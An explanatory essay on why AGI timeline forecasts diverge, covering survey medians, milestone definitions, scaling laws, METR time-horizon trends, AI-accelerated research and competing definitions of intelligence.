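# Bundled worldviews behind AGI timeline positions

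## What an AGI timeline is, and what it means for beliefs to come bundled

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who forecast when it will arrive disagree by decades, and they tend to disagree about other things too. Someone who expects AGI within a few years will often also think that today's methods need little more than extra computing power, that the abilities AI still lacks are within reach, and that businesses will adopt it quickly. Someone who expects it after mid-century will often doubt all of this. These opinions are not themselves forecasts of a date, and in principle a person could hold any combination of them.

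### What a forecast states

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date T at which AI reaches some stated milestone. A person's timeline is a function F(t), the probability they give to T falling in or before year t. People usually quote the median, which is the year in which F passes one half. A timeline is short if its median for AGI is within about ten years of the forecast, and long if the median is later. F need not reach 1. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that AGI never comes has a timeline but no median, because their F never exceeds 0.4.

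The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who are people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the panel's April and May 2026 survey, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Human performance is set at its 2025 level, and running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

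The panelists estimated how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, and in which year that will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of it happening and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

So the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by 0.8, the probability that it does, gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two points puts the 50% mark at about 2057. This estimate is rough because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. Still, reading 2050 as the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not is wrong by several years.

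The spread around a panel median also comes from two sources, disagreement between experts and the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half the variation in expert forecasts across all the questions in LEAP's early surveys. Differences in belief between experts can explain only the disagreement.

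### How much the milestone matters

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts around a different milestone, the "Automated Coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

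The 2028 date and LEAP's 2050 are 22 years apart, but they are for different milestones, so one person could hold both without contradicting themselves. A company could reach the Automated Coder while its systems were still poor at running a hospital's budget or preparing a trial, whereas LEAP's definition requires them to excel in every such job.

A fairer comparison uses the group's later and harder milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By November 2026 the group had brought its dates forward, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The LEAP experts' answers imply about 20% by 2039. TED-AI if anything requires more skill, since it compares AI with the best experts and LEAP compares it with the top tenth of professionals.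 Some of the gap comes from how the forecasts were made. LEAP's survey closed in May, before the evidence that led the AI Futures authors to shorten their timelines. LEAP's definition also requires a product on sale under a price cap, and a majority of panelists must agree that it qualifies. The AI Futures authors also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. But it is hard to explain a gap of more than a decade this way, and the rest looks like a real disagreement about AI.

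Even forecasters can easily overlook the assumption about slowdowns. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear whether its dates allowed for things like government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its authors explicitly assumed the opposite. The group now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Brendan Halstead's numbers from that update also show how much a median leaves out. He gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, lowered from a model's 70% and nearly 90%. His median falls before 2030, but he gives a 20% chance that the milestone is more than eight years away.

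Forecast dates change with the wording of the question, even when the forecasters are much the same. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, the median in July 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027. For the first "general" AI it was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The largest such difference comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey's median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many readers would take those two phrases to mean nearly the same thing, yet the medians are 69 years apart.

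Sarma and colleagues recommend asking which of three events a forecaster has in mind: a capability existing somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; its deployment in widely used products; or the onset of measurable effects on, for example, productivity and jobs. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. But Sarma and colleagues also think that much disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

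### Cruxes and worldviews

A natural way to study such a disagreement is to look for its cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change a person's forecast.

Cruxes differ from person to person, as the events of November 2026 show. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues called this the biggest influence on their new dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that the finding concerns only the automation of AI research. He pointed out that people with long timelines usually dispute the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. They may think, for example, that data from other fields will be slow to collect. Someone with that doubt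 can accept METR's estimate and keep the same date for TED-AI.

Sarma and colleagues define cruxes slightly differently, as specific empirical questions to which different answers generate different timeline estimates. If "generate" means that forecasters derive their dates from their answers, the two definitions are nearly equivalent. If it means only that people who answer differently also give different dates, the definitions differ, because a question could neatly divide people with short timelines from people with long ones even if changing their answer would not change anyone's date.

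A worldview is larger than a crux. The idea is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They say a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, tools for acquiring knowledge, predictions and possibly values, and that these "reinforce each other and form a tight bundle". They add that the two sides do not agree on what the cruxes are. For example, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, regards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, as a central point of dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it because they think the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the technology, where better technical design cannot remove them.

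The two authors use "tight bundle" to describe how people think, but they offer no measurement of it. The phrase also combines several claims that call for different evidence.

### Three things "bundled" can mean

In the loosest sense, a bundle is a set of beliefs on separate questions that people tend to hold together, whatever the reason.

Sometimes the claim is only that the beliefs correlate across people, so knowing what someone thinks about scaling lets you guess, better than chance, what they think about the economy. Researchers can establish this with a survey, without asking how any respondent reasons.

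A stronger claim is that one of a person's beliefs gives them a reason to hold another. Suppose a forecaster thinks that larger models will keep gaining abilities, and for that reason expects them to learn to plan over long periods. If she became convinced that scaling had stopped working, she should become less sure about planning too. To find this kind of link, one has to change a belief, or watch it change, and see which other beliefs change as a result.

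Beliefs may also go together because they share a vocabulary or a method. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people from the *AI 2027* side keep asking them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and treat their lack of a concrete scenario as a deficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasting by detailed scenario makes sense only within the other worldview. The two sides disagree here about what a good answer would look like, and that disagreement can shape their replies to many separate questions, even though neither side is inferring one belief about AI from another.

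Correlation does not require that any belief support any other, as an invented example shows. Take fifty engineers at a start-up and fifty officials at a finance ministry. Each person has a view on whether scaling will produce AGI and a view on whether AI will spread quickly through the economy. At the start-up 80% say yes to each question, and at the ministry 20% do. Everyone has picked up the two opinions separately, from different colleagues, and has never connected them. The numbers then come out like this:

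| | Yes to both | Scaling only | Fast spread only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Ministry | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| All | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

Of the 50 people who believe in scaling, 34 (68%) expect AI to spread quickly, compared with 16 (32%) of the 50 who do not. The correlation coefficient is 0.36, and a pollster who had not recorded where people worked might well conclude that believing in scaling leads people to expect fast adoption. But at the start-up, 32 of the 40 believers in scaling and 8 of the 10 non-believers expect a fast spread, which is 80% of each group. At the ministry, it is 20% of each group. Once you know where somebody works, knowing their view on scaling does not help you predict their view on adoption. If one of the start-up's engineers were persuaded that scaling will fail, she would still expect AI to spread quickly, because her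 expectation was never based on scaling.

People can also infer one belief from another without the two being correlated across a group. Suppose half of a group reasons that rapid technical progress will make AI irresistible to employers, and the other half reasons that it will provoke a backlash and heavy regulation. Everyone draws a conclusion about adoption from a belief about progress, but the two halves reach opposite conclusions, so there may be no correlation across the whole group.

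The "scaling maximalists" described by Sarma and colleagues believe that current designs need only incremental improvement. They also expect rapid adoption and AI-driven acceleration in research, and they put AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, needs new ideas or even replacement, and their dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may share the maximalists' expectation of fast technical progress and still put economic transformation in the 2040s or beyond, so a person's view of the technology doesn't settle their view of the economy. The report bases these categories on a reading of the forecasting literature and doesn't count how many experts fit each one. It calls them ideal types and allows for hybrid views.

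### Four beliefs that bear on the date

People defending an AGI timeline often rely on their answers to four questions. The first is whether scaling, meaning more computation, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods, will be enough to reach AGI. The second is whether intelligence is a single general ability that today's systems already have to some degree, or something that success at tests and tasks does not capture. The third is how hard the missing capabilities are, such as learning continually on the job or carrying out a long project reliably, and so whether they will take a few years of ordinary engineering or discoveries that nobody can schedule. The fourth is whether diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into products, habits, firms and institutions, will be much faster for AI than it was for electricity.

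How much diffusion affects a forecast date depends on the milestone. It matters little for an Automated Coder working inside the company that built it, somewhat more for LEAP's AGI, which has to be on sale at a limited price, and a great deal for forecasts of a transformed economy.

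## The belief that scaling will suffice

People who expect scaling to produce AGI tend to share a reading of the field's history. "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is its best-known statement. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge into their programs, and that these programs kept losing to general methods that could exploit more computation, mainly search and learning. He now doubts that language models are a good example of this lesson.

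Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, gave the idea quantitative support in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the balance between size and data, finding that companies had been making models too large for their training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the company's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget because it was trained on far more text.

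In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated scaling trends to estimate when AGI might arrive. He tracked "effective compute", which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. He estimated that each factor was growing roughly threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. On that basis he thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible.

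Written out as an argument, the case has five premises:

1. A model's prediction error, or loss, falls predictably as computation grows.
2. Lower loss brings useful abilities.
3. The inputs will keep growing for long enough.
4. AI speeds up AI research.
5. Nothing essential is missing that would need a separate breakthrough.

### What the scaling law predicts

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and its score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average score over many tokens is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would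 have a loss of 0.92, while one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and A/N^a is the loss added by having too few of them. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on too little text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

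Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.083 and its data penalty is 0.163, for a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the size penalty by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, and doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data penalty by 2^−0.28, or 0.82. Doing both takes four times the computation, since training computation grows with parameters times tokens, and lowers the loss to about 1.89. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens then rises from 14.4% to 15.1%.

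That is a small gain for four times the computation, and the next fourfold increase gains less. Halving Chinchilla's distance from the floor E would take about a hundred times its computation. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data and put the floor higher, at 1.82, which leaves about a third less room for improvement. The curve is predictable, but relying on it requires exponentially growing inputs.

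*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave outsiders a rare look in November 2026 at how the losses of the company's commercial models have changed. OpenAI measured the losses on internal code that it had kept out of training, so they are not comparable with Hoffmann's. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

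Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau. They are weaker evidence for the scaling law, which relates loss to inputs, not to calendar dates. OpenAI may have spent little on pretraining for three years and then a great deal, or it may have found better methods. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which Raschka would like to see.

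The measurements have problems too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a worry that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a new tokenizer can raise a model's loss even if the model is no worse at predicting text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

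### From lower loss to useful abilities

Pachocki supports the second premise by arguing that most of the techniques in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. A model that can predict the next line of a proof has to capture something about how proofs work. He reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would cover that distance in five or six months at the rate loss has fallen since February 2026, or in about three years at the earlier rate.

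The formula doesn't explain the choice of 0.70, because it has no term for mathematics or anything else a person might want from a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has seen the models, so his window is an informed guess.

Models with the same loss can also differ a great deal. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He set OpenAI's losses beside scores on a general index of capability:

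| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but came third on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lower loss probably does bring abilities, but Mowshowitz reasonably concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining.

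### Whether the inputs can keep growing

AI companies can buy more computation if customers pay for what the companies have already bought. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the part of 2026 it covers. This is about the best evidence of its kind, since it shows that customers as well as investors are paying for the expansion.

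Growth in chips, power stations and budgets must slow at some point. An industry with revenue of $30 billion that grew eightfold every year would match the entire world economy in four years. A forecaster who expects AGI from scaling therefore has to think AGI will arrive before the slowdown. Data is another limit, and it is harder to expand than the supply of chips because there is only one internet. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage on tasks where a computer can check the answers, because the model then generates its own training data.

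People who believe scaling will suffice have to restate that belief in light of Kaplan's December statement that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models.

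The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If physical computation had then grown by half an order of magnitude a year, the rate in Aschenbrenner's count, a leading model of 2026 would have used about 6 × 10^26. Most of the Claude models used less than a sixth of that. A prediction that progress would stall without much larger training runs would have been wrong.

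### Does progress from algorithms count as scaling?

Supporters of scaling can take Kaplan's statement as good news. If progress depends on effective compute, an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result is worth as much as doubling the number of chips, and it costs less. In his essay, Sutton objected to building in human knowledge, not to new algorithms, and large-scale reinforcement learning is the kind of general method he recommended.

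The belief that scaling will suffice becomes empty if every improvement counts as effective compute after the fact, because it then means only that AI will get better until it is good enough. To avoid this, one can ask how much extra computation the old method would have needed to match the new one. The new algorithm works like a bigger computer if the answer is some reasonable multiple, but if no feasible amount would have been enough, it has added something that scaling did not.

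GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of this belief. OpenAI made a larger model with a much lower loss than o3, but it still scored 12 points lower on the index. The comparison is inconclusive because nobody knows what a GPT-4.5 ten or a hundred times larger would have scored, but it suggests that reinforcement learning did more than save money on pretraining.

Scaling up reinforcement learning also did not at first bring the leap that some had expected. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that companies had greatly scaled it up and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress had perhaps been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there had been no very large jumps.

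On a strict definition of scaling, which keeps broadly the same methods throughout, the record since 2023 counts against the belief, because companies needed a new way of training and found one. On a looser definition, the record supports the belief, because the new way was also general and also improved with computation. The choice of definition matters less for a forecast date than the source of the next improvement. If progress came from chips, forecasters could extrapolate from purchase orders. If it comes mainly from algorithms, its speed depends on how quickly researchers find and test ideas, which is harder to predict and doesn't depend on building power stations. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments. If AI can do the research, the argument depends much more on the fourth premise.

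### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence here comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November.

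Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Employees' reports of how much AI helps them are a weak substitute. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026 for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

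Even if the estimate is right, a one-off speed-up is not enough to produce the recursive self-improvement that many people go on to predict, in which progress keeps accelerating. Suppose the stock of computers is fixed and the rate of research is proportional to AI's capability. Let r be the number of times capability doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

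In all three of the following cases, AI is doing the research and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.5, the next three doublings take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some physical limit. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.7, the next two doublings take about 16 and 22 months, because good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

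In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop at the research organisation Forethought, considers what METR's findings imply about each stage of it. The clearest change in his view is that the step from better AI to more research work is much stronger than he had thought. A shortage of computing could weaken the next step, from more work to more total research effort. Some economists hold that extra researchers are of little use without extra computers for their experiments. Davidson thinks the evidence rules out the strong form of this view, because research work grew faster and progress roughly doubled in speed even though the supply of computing did not grow faster. The evidence does not rule out a milder form, in which the shortage appears later. Some new algorithms may also prove useful only in ever larger training runs, in which case a fixed stock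 of computers would slow their discovery. Davidson became only slightly more optimistic about the last step, from research effort back to better AI.

Davidson concludes that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, and that whether progress then keeps accelerating "still could go either way". Even if it does not, he expects automation to make progress two or three times as fast. A short timeline may therefore depend on this more modest speed-up, particularly if the growth in chips slows, but it does not depend on continued acceleration.

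### From 27 hours to a work-year

People who think no ingredient is missing usually point to how steadily models have moved on to longer tasks, rather than to loss curves. METR measures this progress with the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve relating those times to a model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the AI works, and AI is usually several times faster than people when it succeeds.

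*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) reported a task horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models then available, doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon grew faster as companies shifted their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which is some reason to think that new methods arrive when the field needs them.

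A working year of fifty 40-hour weeks is 2,000 hours, or 74 times 27 hours. Growth by that factor takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take about 22 months and end in the autumn of 2028.

Measurement errors could move that date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and the rest had estimates. Changing the task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

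Success half the time is also a low standard for a year's work. Bloom and colleagues found horizons about five times shorter at 80% success. Real work may be harder again. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates at 80% success with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, and finds the estimates 33 times too long. Each of these objections costs a certain number of doublings:

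| Assumption | Months from November 2026 | Work-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 | Autumn 2028 |
| True horizons 2.3 times shorter | 27 | Early 2029 |
| 80% success | 31 | Mid-2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 43 | Mid-2030 |
| 80% success on work inside OpenAI | 49 | End of 2030 |

Someone who accepted the fivefold penalty, the 33-fold penalty and the seven-month doubling time would still expect the curve to reach a work-year in late 2034. Exponential growth quickly overcomes large constant factors, so doubts about the curve's current level cannot support a long timeline. A sceptic has to argue that the growth will slow or that the curve measures the wrong thing.

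Naam also makes the first argument. He finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Four months is a short time to judge a trend by, but if the slower growth continues, it matters much more than the factor of 33.

The second argument is about METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear instructions and can mostly be scored by a computer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the AI with a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A field where AI's horizon is a thousand times shorter is only ten doublings behind, or three years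 at the current pace, but only if AI is improving at the same pace in that field.

Scaling may not suffice. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check success, which it can't do for tasks such as choosing a research direction. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff tried some tasks of this kind in November, asking models to design new AI evaluations, and judged none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. These results show that models fall short, but the fifth premise depends on how fast the gap is closing, and there is much less evidence about that.

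### Which premises support one another

The law relating loss to computation is a measured regularity that doesn't depend on the rest of the argument, and it would still hold if nobody ever trained a larger model. It also lends the rest of the argument little support, because people can accept the law completely and still think that predicting text will never amount to AGI.

Models that do more bring in more revenue, which pays for the additional computation and researchers needed to improve them further. If new models stopped being noticeably more useful, investors would have less reason to fund the next ones. A forecaster who becomes less confident that models will keep gaining useful abilities should therefore also lose some confidence that these inputs will keep growing.

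If AI speeds up research by finding better algorithms, progress can continue after the growth in chips slows. A missing breakthrough may also be less of an obstacle, since AI systems might find it themselves. This is why some people with very short timelines don't worry much about lists of what language models can't do. But the argument works only if AI becomes good at finding new ideas as well as carrying out experiments. Choosing a research direction is hard to check, and AI's progress is least certain on that kind of work.

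The research speed-up therefore lends some support to the claim that nothing essential is missing, but the scaling law and the revenue figures lend almost none. A person can accept the first four premises, believe that AGI requires one more idea as big as deep learning, and expect AGI anywhere from 2030 to the end of the century, depending on who or what they think will find that idea.

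## What different forecasters mean by intelligence

Two people can agree about everything a language model does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. They may only be using the word differently, but if one of them has a theory about where abilities come from, or about how far a machine could surpass people, the disagreement can affect when they expect AGI. Five conceptions of intelligence come up often in arguments about timelines.

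### Success in many environments

The most abstract conception comes from Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they define intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They imagine an agent, π, that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is:

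Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is μ's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

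Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers, but continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns is behaving intelligently even if it is sometimes wrong, and under these weights it does well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. An odd consequence of the weights is that success in hospitals and law courts hardly counts, because those environments take very long programs to describe.

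The formula doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. Nobody can compute K exactly, and no point on the scale marks the human level. The lack of a human mark fits the view that AI will pass through the human range without slowing down, but it isn't evidence for that view.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to account for how a system got its skills, because with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, developers can reach any level of performance at one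 task without making the system better at learning others.

Chollet also disagreed with Legg and Hutter's wish for a single scale covering all possible minds. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, and that for now researchers can meaningfully assess intelligence only on tasks relevant to humans.

His definition is hard to apply to language models because it separates a learning system from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, a training algorithm for games is the learning system, and the finished network that plays one game is the skill program. If a trained language model is a skill program, the intelligence belongs to the training process, which needed trillions of words and looks very inefficient. But a finished model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and it looks much more efficient if judged on that alone.

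Chollet designed a test, ARC, whose puzzles each show a few coloured grids changing according to a rule that the solver has to infer. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic notions such as objects and counting. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said it was not AGI. ARC Prize released a harder version in 2025.

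Someone who thinks like Chollet will base their AGI date on how fast the amount of training AI needs to learn a new skill is falling. A long list of skills that AI has mastered will impress them less, because each may have taken a lot of training.

### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten and give each a tenth of the total:

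| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

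The total in the bottom row rose by 30 points in the 29 months between OpenAI's releases of the two models. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all. If each ability continued along its own straight line, those three would never rise, and the total would stop at 77%. Two models are too few for either forecast, but the comparison shows that a date can depend on abilities whose lack of progress is not visible in the total.

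Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the scores are averaged, using a family of means with an adjustable exponent p. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower exponents penalise weak abilities more. If a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth, its ordinary average is 91%, its geometric mean (p = 0) is 79% and its harmonic mean (p = −1) is 53%. Someone who thinks the weakest ability limits all the others will therefore see AGI as further away, even if they accept every individual score.

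One clear advantage of the ten headings, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, is that psychologists fixed the structure beforehand, so an AI company can't pass by choosing the abilities its model happens to have. The same paper observes that the definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say their score does not directly predict automation.

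### LeCun's denial and Hassabis's reply

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks the concept of "general intelligence" makes no sense. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the public exchange this provoked in December 2025. LeCun said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave chess as an example, saying humans play it poorly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He thinks intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan.

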